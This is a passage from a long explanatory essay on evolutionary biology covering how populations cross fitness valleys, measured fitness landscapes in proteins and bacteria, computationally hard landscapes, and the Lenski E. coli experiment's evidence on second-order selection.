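Suppose a population has a million members (N = 10⁶), each step has a mutation probability of one in a hundred million (μ = 10⁻⁸), and the full adaptation gives a 1% advantage (s = 0.01). A particular first mutation then arises about once every hundred generations. The average wait for the full adaptation is 1/(Nμp) generations, where p is the chance that one such mutation leads to it.

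| Effect of the first mutation alone | Chance that it leads to success | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% benefit, no second mutation needed | 1 in 100 | 10 thousand |
| None | 1 in 100 thousand | 10 million |
| 0.01% cost | 1 in 1 million | 100 million |
| 1% cost | 1 in 100 million | 10 billion |
| Lethal | 1 in 10 billion | 1 trillion |

When the first mutation is lethal, both have to occur in the same individual at once. For a microbe that divides every hour, the wait is about 14 months for a directly useful mutation, 1,100 years for a pair whose first mutation is neutral, and 1.1 million years for a pair whose first mutation reduces fitness by 1%. For an animal with one generation a year, the last wait is more than twice the age of the Earth.

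This example meets the conditions under which the formulas hold. A line of neutral intermediates must be able to grow to about 1/√(μs), or 100,000 individuals, while remaining a small part of the population. A population of a million is ten times that size, which is just large enough for a rough answer. A 1% fitness disadvantage is far above 2√(μs), which is 0.002%, so μs/δ is the right formula for that row. With that disadvantage, tunnelling is more likely than sequential fixation in any population above about 1,400.

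Finally, Nμ has to be well below one, so that one successful line doesn't have to compete with others. Here it is 0.01. *Tunneling in Spatial Moran Models* quotes a theorem for neutral intermediates with a similar range of validity. The theorem concerns the time until the first double mutant appears, and it requires N to be well above 1/√μ and well below 1/μ, which here are ten thousand and a hundred million.

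Weissman and colleagues checked their formulas against computer simulations, with 500 runs for each combination of parameter values. The formulas matched the simulations closely except near Nμ = 1, where the approximations break down and the formulas were accurate only to within about 30%.

If the intermediate is neutral, needing a second mutation with odds of one in a hundred million makes the wait only a thousand times longer, rather than a hundred million times, because the second mutation has so many opportunities to occur. The wait is not much longer if the intermediate is slightly harmful. By the usual rule, selection in a population of a million can act on fitness differences larger than about one in a million. But an intermediate that lowers fitness by three in a million lengthens the wait by only about 16%, since its lineage will usually succeed or die out by chance before selection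 has much effect.

Many pairs of mutations may also be useful. A genome of a million DNA letters has three million possible single changes and about 4.5 trillion possible pairs. Useful pairs could therefore outnumber useful single mutations even if a much smaller fraction of pairs is useful. Weissman and colleagues conclude that populations could plausibly acquire such pairs even when useful single mutations are available, and they cite an analysis of an influenza surface protein in which this seems to have happened.

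If a hundred different second mutations would complete the adaptation instead of one, the wait is a hundred times shorter when the intermediate is harmful but only ten times shorter when it is neutral. With a neutral intermediate, the line carrying the first mutation must still grow unusually large, and having more useful second mutations only reduces the size it has to reach.

### Why a middling population waits longest

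Sequential fixation becomes slower as the population grows, while tunnelling becomes faster. If the harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1% and the other values are unchanged, a population of 100 crosses by sequential fixation in a few hundred million generations. The wait is longest, at more than five trillion generations, in a population of about 1,700. Such a population is too large for drift to fix the harmful mutation often, but too small to produce many intermediates. In larger populations, tunnelling becomes the main route, and the wait falls to ten billion generations in a population of a million and ten million generations in a population of a billion.

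So the population of 100 crosses this valley dozens of times faster than the population of a million. Small populations don't have an advantage in general, because drift also fixes harmful mutations that never contribute to an adaptation. But the faster crossing suggests that a large population might do better if it were divided into small groups, an idea that goes back to Wright.

Bitbol and Schwab (2013), in *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, found that dividing a population greatly speeds up crossing only if each group is small enough to cross by sequential fixation. At best, the whole population crosses as fast as its fastest group. If we split the million individuals into 10,000 isolated groups of 100, the fastest group would take about a million generations to cross, compared with ten billion for the undivided population. Migration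 must be frequent enough to carry the new type to other groups, but rare enough not to keep replacing the intermediates with the original type.

### A hill on one side and a valley on the other

The cases so far gave the population only one route to higher fitness. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled a population with two. On one route, a single mutation is beneficial immediately. On the other, the first mutation is neutral or harmful, but a second can produce a double mutant that is fitter than the mutant on the first route. Individuals that combine mutations from both routes have very low fitness, so the population can't follow both. They calculated how often the double mutant takes over and compared the results with simulations, using 1,000 runs for each set of parameter values.

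They found that mid-sized populations are the "greediest", meaning the most likely to take the immediate gain even if it leads to a dead end. Smaller and larger populations cross the valley more often. The table applies their formulas to an uphill mutation with a 1% fitness advantage and a pair of mutations with a 2% advantage and a neutral intermediate. All mutation probabilities are one in a hundred million, as before.

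| Population size | Chance of taking the two-mutation route |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.4% |
| 10 billion | 4% |
| 200 billion | about 50% |
| 1 trillion | 97% |

The chance of crossing is lowest at a population size somewhere between ten thousand and a billion. In very large populations it is 1 − e^(−2NΓ), where N is the population size and Γ combines the mutation rates and the strengths of selection. The population size needed for a given chance of crossing is roughly proportional to 1/μ², where μ is the mutation rate, so a tenfold higher mutation rate reduces it about a hundredfold. With the rates used here, only enormous populations usually cross instead of evolving the change with the immediate gain.

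Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, found a related pattern when they simulated bacteria repeatedly transferred to fresh medium, using fitness landscapes with many peaks. Large populations often became trapped on local peaks because they followed nearly the same path each time. Smaller populations took more varied paths and sometimes found higher peaks, though there could be a trade-off between the speed of adaptation and the height reached.

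Ochs and Desai call the chance that the double mutant takes over a measure of "evolutionary foresight". It measures where populations end up, and nothing in the model predicts the consequences of a mutation. By the same formulas, the population of ten takes the route to the double mutant 33% of the time when the double mutant has a 2% advantage, and still 31% of the time when it is no better than the original type, because drift carries the population across almost regardless of the double mutant's fitness.

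In a population of a trillion, the double mutant's advantage matters a great deal, but only once a double mutant exists. Until then, intermediates arise and die out at the same rates whether or not a second mutation would help them. The population produces so many intermediates that some mutate again before the uphill mutation has finished spreading. Selection then favours the double mutants because they are already reproducing faster than everyone else. An engineer with foresight would turn down the small improvement to keep the better design within reach, but selection spreads the small improvement anyway, so the double mutants win only if they arise in time.

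Bovier, Coquille and Smadi (2018), in *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition*, proved that the waiting time to cross a fitness valley follows an exponential distribution when mutations are rare enough, but not so rare that the population dies out first. A population that has waited ten million generations is therefore no closer to crossing than it was at the start. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) describes crossing as very rare but "itself a fast event". In the example where the first mutation reduces fitness by 1%, the average wait is ten billion generations, but the successful line typically carries that mutation alone for only about a hundred generations.

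### Wider valleys and deeper ones

Some adaptations need three or more mutations before any of them is beneficial. If every intermediate is clearly harmful, the chance that a first mutation succeeds is s multiplied by μ/δ for each intermediate stage. With μ at one in a hundred million and δ at 1%, each extra stage makes the wait a million times longer. In the population of a million, the wait grows from ten billion generations for two mutations to ten million billion (10¹⁶) for three.

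Making the fitness valley deeper has much less effect. In the two-mutation case, raising the intermediate's fitness disadvantage from 1% to 10% makes the wait ten times longer, and making the intermediate lethal makes it a hundred times longer than at 1%.

van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, found the same contrast in a different model. A population starts on a peak, and the target genotype is w mutations away through a valley of uniform depth. Their approximate formula for the average time until someone reaches the target is

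time ∝ (1 / (w! N μ)) × (ln σ / μ)^(w − 1).

Here σ is the fitness of the peak divided by that of the valley, so for a shallow valley ln σ is roughly the fitness loss δ. The factor w! counts the orders in which the mutations can occur. Because the width w is in the exponent and the depth is only in the base, a population is most likely to leave a peak where the surrounding valley is narrowest, even if it is shallower elsewhere. Their simulations support the formula for populations of a few hundred with very high mutation rates, which kept the runs short.

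The width of a fitness valley matters more than its depth, which is the opposite of what the word "landscape" suggests to a physicist. A particle in an energy landscape crosses a barrier when random jolts from heat push it over. The waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height, but once the particle is up, it can cross a long flat top fairly easily. In evolution, a single mutation can take an individual to the bottom of a deep valley. Its descendants must then survive there in competition with the fitter majority, and in a wider valley they have to survive for longer or mutate again sooner.

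Needing more mutations is much less of an obstacle when the intermediate stages are neutral. If the population of a million needs three mutations and both intermediate stages are neutral, the wait is about 110 million generations, only eleven times as long as for two mutations. The population is too small to tunnel through both stages, so the first mutation usually reaches fixation by drift, which takes a hundred million generations, and the other two then follow by tunnelling.

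van Nimwegen and Crutchfield accordingly conclude that populations usually escape by neutral paths where these exist. Many genotypes can have the same fitness and be connected by single mutations, forming what biologists call a neutral network. A population can drift through such a network for a long time with no visible change until one member happens to be a single mutation away from something better. An observer who saw only the organisms' traits would think the population was stuck on a peak.

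### What sex changes

*The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) added recombination to the two-mutation model. Recombination brings mutations together, but it can also separate them when a double mutant mates with an ordinary individual.

Recombination separates the two genes with probability r when they pass to the next generation. While double mutants are rare, nearly all their mates lack both mutations, so the double mutants increase at a rate of about s − r, where s is the pair's selective advantage. If r is greater than s, recombination breaks up the pair faster than selection can spread it. A pair with a 1% advantage can therefore spread only if its genes lie within about one centimorgan of each other. Genes on different chromosomes have an r of one half, far above the advantage of almost any pair.

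A little recombination speeds up crossing, and the best rate is about half of s. In one example, the population has a hundred million members, each mutation alone lowers fitness by 0.005%, and the pair raises it by 5%. Recombination at the best rate then makes the wait about 20 times shorter than without sex. For some other values the gain reaches several orders of magnitude. When the intermediates are effectively neutral, the benefit is small, about a factor of two in another example, because a single neutral lineage can sometimes grow large enough to succeed by itself.

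Frequent recombination can make the wait much longer. In the example with a hundred million individuals, putting the two genes on different chromosomes makes it about 200 times longer than without sex. The double mutants cannot spread as a unit, so each mutation has to spread separately. As with part B in Yudkowsky's example, each one's average benefit depends on how common the other is. A mutation that reduces fitness by δ on its own has a net advantage only once its partner's frequency exceeds roughly δ/s. Until then, selection makes both mutations rarer, and only drift can make them more common.

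When this happens, the logarithm of the waiting time is roughly Nδ²/s, so the wait grows exponentially with population size. If the population is again a million, and the pair raises fitness by 1% while each mutation alone lowers it by 0.1%, both mutations have to drift up to nearly 10% of the population at the same time. The wait would be about a billion generations without sex, but the fuller formula of Weissman and colleagues gives about 10⁴⁵ generations with the genes on different chromosomes.

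van Nimwegen and Crutchfield had criticised older models for assuming that a whole population has to cross the valley together. The criticism is right for asexual populations, in which a single line can cross while everyone else stays on the peak. With frequent recombination, the older picture is much closer to the truth.

This problem does not arise in shallow valleys. In the same population of a million, mutations that reduce fitness by well under 0.01% are too weakly selected against to be kept rare, and frequent recombination changes the crossing time very little. Sexual populations should therefore cross shallow valleys about as easily as asexual ones, or more easily when the two sites are close together, as they are within a single gene. Sexual populations can almost never cross deep valleys between distant genes. Weissman and colleagues cite some evidence that, in nature, pairs of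 changes that compensate for each other occur less often when the two sites are far apart.

### How far strict hill-climbing fails

A strict hill-climber would never make any of these crossings. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) tested how much difference this makes, using digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The experimenters blocked harmful mutations in some populations and allowed them in others. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness, because some of the harmful mutations were stepping stones to combinations that the restricted populations could not reach. How often harmful mutations help long-term adaptation in living things depends on the shape of real fitness landscapes, including how often there is an uphill path instead.

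Strict hill-climbing also distinguishes too sharply between mutations that raise fitness and those that lower it. Weissman and colleagues show that an intermediate with a small enough advantage behaves just like a neutral one, because its lineage usually succeeds or dies out before the advantage has any effect. In the population of a million, this is true of advantages well below one in 100,000. The population takes such a step by chance, even though the step raises fitness.

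Hill-climbing is still a good description of selection when an adaptation is more than two or three mutations away and the intermediate steps are clearly harmful. In a billion generations, an asexual population of a million could expect to acquire a particular pair of mutations if the first lowers fitness by no more than about 0.1%. If the adaptation needed three mutations, with a 0.1% fitness disadvantage at each intermediate stage, the average wait would be a hundred trillion generations. Populations can acquire adaptations that need more mutations if they are larger or have many useful combinations nearby.

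Selection does not raise the mutation rate to prepare for future crossings. Mutating ten times as often would shorten the wait for a pair of mutations about 30-fold if the intermediate is neutral and 100-fold if it is clearly harmful. But most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and a lineage that mutates more often suffers that harm in every generation, while the benefit arrives much later or not at all. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* identifies this difference in timing as the central problem. On landscapes with many peaks and valleys, selection does not settle on the mutation rate that would be best for the population in the long run.

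## How often real fitness landscapes block the way

The waiting times for crossing a fitness valley matter only if populations can't easily reach better genotypes through single mutations that are each beneficial. Biologists look for such routes by building every combination of a few mutations, measuring how well each one performs, and checking which sequences of single mutations improve performance at every step.

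In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues published an experiment of this kind on TEM-1, a bacterial enzyme in the β-lactamase family that destroys penicillin and related antibiotics. They picked five mutations that together have a large effect on resistance. Five mutations make 32 combinations and can occur in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). According to the review *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance*, selection could follow only 18 of the 120. Each of the other 102 includes at least one step that does not increase resistance.

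So most orders are closed, but a population can still reach the fully resistant enzyme because it needs only one open route. The count of 120 also leaves out routes on which a mutation appears, disappears and appears again. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reports that including these raises the total to 18 billion, but only 27 of them increase resistance at every step, up from 18 without backtracking. Roy also found that allowing steps that leave resistance unchanged opens more routes. Some researchers therefore count a route as accessible if fitness never falls along it, as in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*.

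### Going round a valley

With only two versions of each site, there are few ways round an obstacle, but real proteins have 20 possible amino acids at each site. Suppose a protein has amino acids a and b at two sites. Changing both to A and B would improve it, but either change alone would make it worse. This is the two-mutation valley of the previous section, which biologists call reciprocal sign epistasis. If a third amino acid, X, also fits at the first site, the protein may be able to avoid the valley by taking three steps instead of two, from ab to Xb to XB to AB, improving each time.

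Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, measured how often such routes exist. They made nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four sites in GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They measured fitness by how well each variant folded and bound its target in a test tube. They first looked at 29 sets of four mutations that together turned the natural protein into a fitter one. Of the 24 possible orders for each set, between 1 and 12 increased fitness at every step.

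They then examined about 20,000 valleys of the ab-to-AB kind. More than 40% had a way round through a third amino acid at one of the two sites. Fewer than 20% had a way round through a temporary change at another site, but this experiment varied only two other sites, and a whole protein has many more.

Across the whole landscape, 15 peaks were higher than the natural protein. When Wu and colleagues allowed only direct routes, 34% of variants had an uphill path to all 15, and allowing indirect routes raised this to 93%. The team had chosen four sites that interact unusually strongly, so valleys should be more common there than in most of the protein. But they also treated any change of amino acid as one step, whereas a single change to the DNA can produce only about 6 of the 19 alternatives. Applying this restriction reduced the number of variants within reach, but indirect routes still helped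 substantially.

### Why more dimensions help, and when they do not

GB1 has 56 amino acids, so it has 56 × 19 = 1,064 neighbours that differ by one amino acid, and only one of them needs to be fitter to provide a way up. If fitness values were completely random, a genotype with D neighbours would be a peak with probability 1/(D + 1), the chance that it is the fittest of the D + 1 genotypes. That is 1 in 28 for a stretch of nine DNA letters, which has 27 neighbours, and 1 in 61 for a stretch of 20, which has 60.

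But the number of genotypes grows much faster than the number of neighbours. On a random landscape, a sequence of nine letters would have about 9,400 peaks, and one of 20 letters about 18 billion. Adding letters makes any particular genotype less likely to be a peak but greatly increases the total number of peaks. Whether a population gets stuck on a poor peak therefore depends on how the landscape differs from a random one, especially on whether fit genotypes tend to have fit neighbours.

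Neutral changes help in another way. If a population on a nine-letter landscape drifts to an equally fit neighbour, 24 genotypes that were two mutations away are now one mutation away. In a gene of 1,000 letters, the number is 2,997. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* describes RNA landscapes on which most peaks are plateaus, because many sequences fold into the same shape. Many more genotypes are one mutation away from a plateau than from a single genotype, so it is more likely that one of them is fitter.

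Both kinds of detour require epistasis, the interaction between mutations that also creates fitness valleys. If a mutation had the same effect on every genetic background, a neutral step would bring the population next to new genotypes but would not make any new improvements available.

Neutral networks may extend a long way. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* searched for routes between two β-lactamases that differ at 163 positions, using a computer model trained on known proteins to score how plausible each intermediate was. Routes that made the changes in random order passed through implausible proteins. A guided search found routes on which every intermediate scored about as well as the two ends. These scores are predictions, and nobody measured the intermediates' fitness. The search also compared many partial routes and kept the best, which a drifting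 population cannot do.

### Rugged landscapes that are easy to climb, and some that are not

According to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, biologists had measured fewer than 20 fitness landscapes by 2014, none with more than eight varying sites. Gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing have since made it possible to measure much larger ones.

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, edited nine DNA letters in a gene of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The letters specify three neighbouring amino acids in an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. Nine letters allow 262,144 versions of the gene. The experimenters tested 99.7% of these by measuring how well bacteria carrying each one grew in a dose of the drug too low to kill the population. About 93% of the versions did not work.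 The landscape they analysed contains about 18,000 working versions and about 117,000 broken ones a single mutation away from a working one. It has 514 peaks, of which 408 are lower than the natural gene and 74 are high, with at least a hundred times the natural gene's resistance.

In a million simulated climbs from random starting points, 76.5% reached a high peak, after an average of fewer than six mutations, even though about four-fifths of the peaks are low. A more detailed simulation, with competing mutations and realistic population sizes, gave 73%. Most climbs avoided the low peaks because very few routes led to them. A typical low peak could be reached from only 28 versions of the gene, compared with more than 93,000 for a typical high peak.

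Papkou and colleagues trace this pattern to one position in the enzyme. All the high peaks have aspartate or glutamate there, two similar amino acids encoded by similar DNA sequences. A population that acquires either one usually has many uphill routes to a high peak. The shortest uphill route to a high peak was on average less than one mutation longer than the shortest route of any kind, so detours contributed little to the peaks' accessibility.

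The 76.5% figure does not predict how real bacteria would fare. About 87% of the versions in the landscape do not work, so most of the simulated climbs began with a broken enzyme. The natural gene already has aspartate at the crucial position, which probably makes it a better starting point than most.

*How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, describes another study of the same kind of enzyme, in which most starting sequences could reach the highest peak. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) likewise conclude in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* that high peaks can be reachable from many starting sequences even when a landscape has many peaks.

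But it does not have to. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied short stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins bind and turn a nearby gene up or down. They varied eight letters in the binding sites of three such proteins, CRP, Fis and IHF, and measured how strongly each variant reduced the activity of a gene for a fluorescent protein. They then simulated evolution, assuming that stronger regulation meant higher fitness.

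| Landscape | DNA letters varied | Peaks | Climbs that end on a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim resistance | 9 | 514 | 76.5% |
| CRP binding sites | 8 | 2,154 | 10% |
| Fis binding sites | 8 | 2,312 | 15% |
| IHF binding sites | 8 | 2,453 | 13% |

Populations on the binding-site landscapes mostly got stuck, but they did nearly three times as well as populations on landscapes with the same values shuffled at random. In populations of only 100, where drift sometimes carries a harmful mutation to fixation, the share that reached a high peak rose to between 18% and 21%.

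The contrast with the resistance landscape depends partly on the definition of a high peak. Westmann and colleagues counted a peak as high only if it regulated more strongly than a natural site already known to be strong. For Fis and IHF, the natural sites scored 0.97 and 0.95 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a population could evolve quite strong regulation and still be counted as failing to reach a high peak.

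Gaps and errors in the data may also exaggerate the number of peaks. After quality checks, the three landscapes lacked 34% to 51% of their genotypes, and a variant can look like a peak because its only better neighbour is missing. Random measurement errors also create false peaks. Shuffling the values controls for the gaps, because the shuffled landscapes have the same ones, but it does not remove the errors. Even so, the difference between 76.5% and 10% is large enough to show that one navigable landscape is a poor basis for predicting whether another will be navigable.

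### What the measured landscapes leave out

All of these experiments cover a tiny part of a genome. A gene of 500 DNA letters has about 10³⁰¹ possible versions, so no one will ever measure its complete landscape. The experimenters also picked sites they already knew affected resistance, binding or regulation, and other sites may have more or fewer valleys.

The experiments also include few combinations of mutations in different genes. We therefore cannot use them to determine how often a fitness valley blocks the evolution of a new organ or body plan, or whether every route from our retina to the opposite layout passes through a blind stage.

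Each landscape also applies to only one environment. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* (2023) notes that Papkou and colleagues would have found a different landscape at a different temperature or dose of trimethoprim. The variants at some of their high peaks protect bacteria against a chemically modified version of the drug, but at least one of the mutations found at other peaks does not. In experiments, another β-lactamase reached the highest level of resistance only when two antibiotics were present together. A change in conditions can therefore open a route that was blocked, or allow fitness to keep rising from what used to be a peak.

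Evidence on how often natural populations cross fitness valleys is mostly indirect. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* simulated very small proteins under conditions like those in human mitochondria. Extrapolating to somewhat larger proteins, it estimates that about one gene lineage in ten would cross a valley roughly 0.6% deep in six million years. But in the deepest crossings, the second mutation largely undid the first by restoring a similar amino acid at the same site, so these crossings do little to bring the population to a new peak.

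### When even the nearest peak is out of reach

The simulated climbs on these small landscapes ended within a few steps, on a high peak or a low one. Wright likewise expected that, in general, "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak" (quoted in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, 2023), and he worried about what would happen afterwards. But the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that on some landscapes selection cannot reach any peak in a reasonable time.

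Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, distinguishes easy and hard families of landscapes. In an easy family, a population can always reach a local peak in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of genes, n, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In a hard family, some landscapes need a number of steps that eventually outgrows every such power, as 2ⁿ does. Computer scientists commonly use this distinction to separate feasible problems from infeasible ones. It concerns how the number of steps grows with n, so a hard landscape with few genes may still take little time.

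A landscape can be hard to climb even if it has only one peak and no valley in the way. The following example uses invented numbers but follows the pattern of Kaznatcheev's construction. Four genes can each carry one mutation, labelled A, B, C and D respectively, and the fittest available mutant always takes over. The original type has a fitness of 100. A alone raises it to 103, B or C alone raises it to 101, and D alone lowers it slightly. The peak, at 110, is the combination of C and D.

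| Step | Route that selection takes | Fitness | Direct route | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No mutations | 100 | No mutations | 100 |
| 1 | A | 103 | C | 101 |
| 2 | A, B | 104 | C, D | 110 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 105 | | |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 106 | | |
| 5 | B, C, D | 109 | | |
| 6 | C, D | 110 | | |

The direct route takes two steps, and both increase fitness. Selection misses it because A initially increases fitness more than C does, even though having C would raise the benefit of D by nine points. Once C and D are both present, A and B become harmful, and the population has to lose them. Looking just two steps ahead would have avoided this detour.

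If two more genes are added in the same way, the population must travel the whole route, acquire the new pair of mutations, and then travel an equally long route to put the first four genes back as they were. Every extra pair therefore doubles the number of steps and adds two. With n genes the total is 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2, which is 14 for six genes, 2,046 for 20 and about two billion for 60. With 120 genes, a population taking one step per second would need about five times the age of the universe. Yet every genotype on the landscape has an uphill route to the peak that changes only the genes that differ from those at the peak, which takes at most 120 steps.

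In this construction, a population takes a very long time to reach the peak if the fittest mutant always wins. On other landscapes with a single peak, the same happens if a random improvement spreads each time. Landscapes with several peaks can be worse, because from some starting points every uphill route to every peak is exponentially long, so foresight would not help a population find a short one.

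Kaznatcheev also extends the argument to populations that can cross valleys, exchange genes or evolve in any other way that a computer could simulate efficiently. This version relies on the unproven assumption that no fast method can find a local peak on every landscape of a certain kind. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) notes that most researchers believe this assumption.

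Simple interactions between genes can be enough to make a landscape hard to climb. If each gene has two versions and genes interact only in pairs, the number of steps grows no faster than the square of the number of genes, provided that each gene interacts with at most two others or the network of interactions has no loops. But Kaznatcheev (2024), in *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth*, cites a construction in which no gene interacts with more than four others and every uphill route from some starting point is exponentially long. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) shows that interactions with a single extra gene can be enough to create exponentially long climbs.

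In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) conclude that, on many landscapes, the time a population needs to find a sequence with a new function grows exponentially with the sequence's length. This holds even when selection favours changes towards the target across a wide area of the landscape.

### What a worst case says about organisms

These are worst-case results. A family of landscapes counts as hard if it contains one bad landscape with one bad starting point, even if populations climb nearly all the others quickly. Kaznatcheev says the proofs do not establish how common hard landscapes are in nature. Kaznatcheev would expect them to be rare if interactions between genes were drawn at random in the way biologists' models usually assume. They might be common if landscapes with short descriptions were more likely to occur in nature,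 since the hard constructions follow simple repeating rules. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

A population can also be well adapted without reaching a peak. Even on a hard landscape, it can fairly quickly reach a genotype that no single mutation improves by more than, say, 1%. The very small improvements that remain may never run out. If the fittest mutant wins at each step, the best available advantage on Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken. After a thousand steps it would be on the order of 0.1%, and in an ordinary population it would eventually become too small for selection to act on.

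Kaznatcheev suggests looking for hard landscapes where a well-established gene is still not at a peak, and compares two genes in yeast. Experimenters found none fitter than the natural version among 981 single mutants of the first gene, which makes a small RNA molecule 333 letters long. Two of the 207 single mutants of the second gene, which makes a transfer RNA of 72 letters, were significantly fitter. The second gene is therefore a candidate for a hard landscape, but a simpler explanation is that it is at a peak in the wild, where yeast evolved, and not in the laboratory.

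The complete landscapes biologists have measured are too small to settle the question. In a landscape of eight genes with two versions each, the winding route would take only 30 steps.

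## Bacterial experiments on short-term gain and later potential

Biologists can also study how early gains affect later ones by letting organisms evolve for thousands of generations and then restarting evolution from an earlier point. This does not require mapping a fitness landscape. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the American biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain in 1988. The populations have since passed 70,000 generations.

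Each population of asexual bacteria lives in a flask of dilute glucose. Every day the researchers transfer 1% of the population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold (about 6.6 doublings) before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample. The frozen cells stay alive, so they can later thaw them, compare them with their descendants, and let them evolve again from the same starting point.

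To measure fitness, the experimenters grow two strains together and compare how fast they multiply. A strain with a 10% advantage doubles 1.1 times in the time its competitor doubles once. This corresponds to a selection coefficient (s) of about 0.07 on the scale used so far.

### The line that was behind and won

In one of the twelve populations, a line of bacteria with mutations in a gene called *topA* and a group of genes called *rbs* took over between generations 1,000 and 1,500. For *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) picked four clones, each grown from a single cell, from the frozen sample of generation 500, when this line still coexisted with others. Two clones belonged to the line that would take over, and two belonged to lines that would die out.

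All four were between 13% and 23% fitter than the ancestor, but the future winners were on average 6.3% less fit than the future losers. At that gap, the ratio of winners to losers falls about 80-fold every hundred generations. Woods and colleagues calculated that the future winners would have gone extinct in about 350 generations if the gap had stayed the same. They also tested whether being rare gave an advantage, which could have kept the weaker line going, and found no evidence that it did.

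The winners might have been lucky because a very good mutation happened to arise in their line first, or they might have had better prospects from the start. To find out which, the experimenters founded ten new populations from each of the four clones and let all 40 evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two kinds had coexisted in the original flask.

Each new population began as an equal mixture of two versions of the same clone, differing only in a harmless marker that changes colony colour. If one colour started to take over, a beneficial mutation had arisen in a cell of that colour. The first mutations to spread among the future winners raised fitness by about 1.8 percentage points more than those among the future losers. This alone would still have left the winners about 4.5% behind. After 883 generations, however, cells from the winners' replays were on average 2.1% fitter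 than cells from the losers' replays. The winners' line had better prospects, although some of its replays still ended up behind some of the losers'.

Genome sequencing pointed to part of the reason. The future losers had a *topA* mutation too, but it changed the neighbouring amino acid. The gene makes an enzyme that helps control how tightly the DNA is twisted, which affects the activity of many other genes. In the replays, 6 of the 20 populations descended from future winners acquired mutations in *spoT*, a gene that also regulates many others. None of the 20 descended from future losers did. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

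Woods and colleagues then inserted the *spoT* mutation that had spread in the original population into one clone of each kind. It greatly increased the future winner's fitness but had no significant effect on the future loser's. Finally, they built strains that differed from the ancestor only in *topA* and *spoT*. The *spoT* mutation raised fitness by about 9% in the ancestor and by about as much alongside the winners' *topA* mutation, but by little or nothing alongside the losers' *topA* mutation.

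The *spoT* improvement had therefore been available from the beginning, before the winners acquired their *topA* mutation, and the losers' *topA* mutation had closed it off. This cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the winners' replays improved without any change in *spoT*. A higher mutation rate does not seem to explain the rest, since four sequenced descendants of the winners had acquired 16 new mutations between them, and four descendants of the losers 15.

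### Why the win needed no foresight

At generation 500, the possibility of a useful *spoT* mutation gave the future winners no advantage, and selection was removing them from the population. Their *topA* mutation had become common because it immediately made cells multiply faster, by about 13% when the experimenters put it into the ancestor. The later mutations that rescued the line also spread because of their immediate benefits.

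The rescue depended on timing. If the first new mutation narrowed the gap from 6.3% to 4.5%, as in the replays, a decline that would have taken 350 generations would take about 490, leaving more time for a second and third improvement to arise.

If the faster lines had taken over first, every cell with the winners' *topA* mutation would have died out, and *spoT* mutations would have been nearly useless to the remaining cells. The population would have continued to adapt through other mutations, but judging by the replays, it would probably have been about 2% less fit some 900 generations later. Reversing the losers' *topA* mutation could have made *spoT* mutations useful again, but would probably have reduced fitness at first, because the *topA* mutation was beneficial by itself.

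It is unclear how likely the slower line was to survive. In the replays, each clone evolved separately for 883 generations, so no fitter line could eliminate the future winners, as one could have in the original flask. Woods and colleagues also chose these clones knowing which line had won. Their experiment shows that a line with better prospects can overtake a fitter one, but it does not show how often such lines die out before they can do so.

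The chance should be higher in large asexual populations, where several lines can coexist long enough to acquire further mutations. Large populations avoid the greedy outcome in Ochs and Desai's model for a similar reason. In sexual populations, the fate of a whole line would matter less, because recombination could combine the *spoT* mutation with a different version of *topA*.

Woods and colleagues call the process second-order selection, because a line's capacity to improve affects its success through the descendants it later produces.

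### A new food after 31,000 generations

The flasks also contain citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of glucose. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace this to a 1950 recipe for the medium, in which the extra citrate made penicillin more effective in a procedure for isolating mutants. Later laboratories kept the extra citrate without needing it. *E. coli* can use citrate where there is no oxygen, but it normally cannot take citrate up when oxygen is present, as it is in these flasks, so the bacteria could not use this large supply of food.

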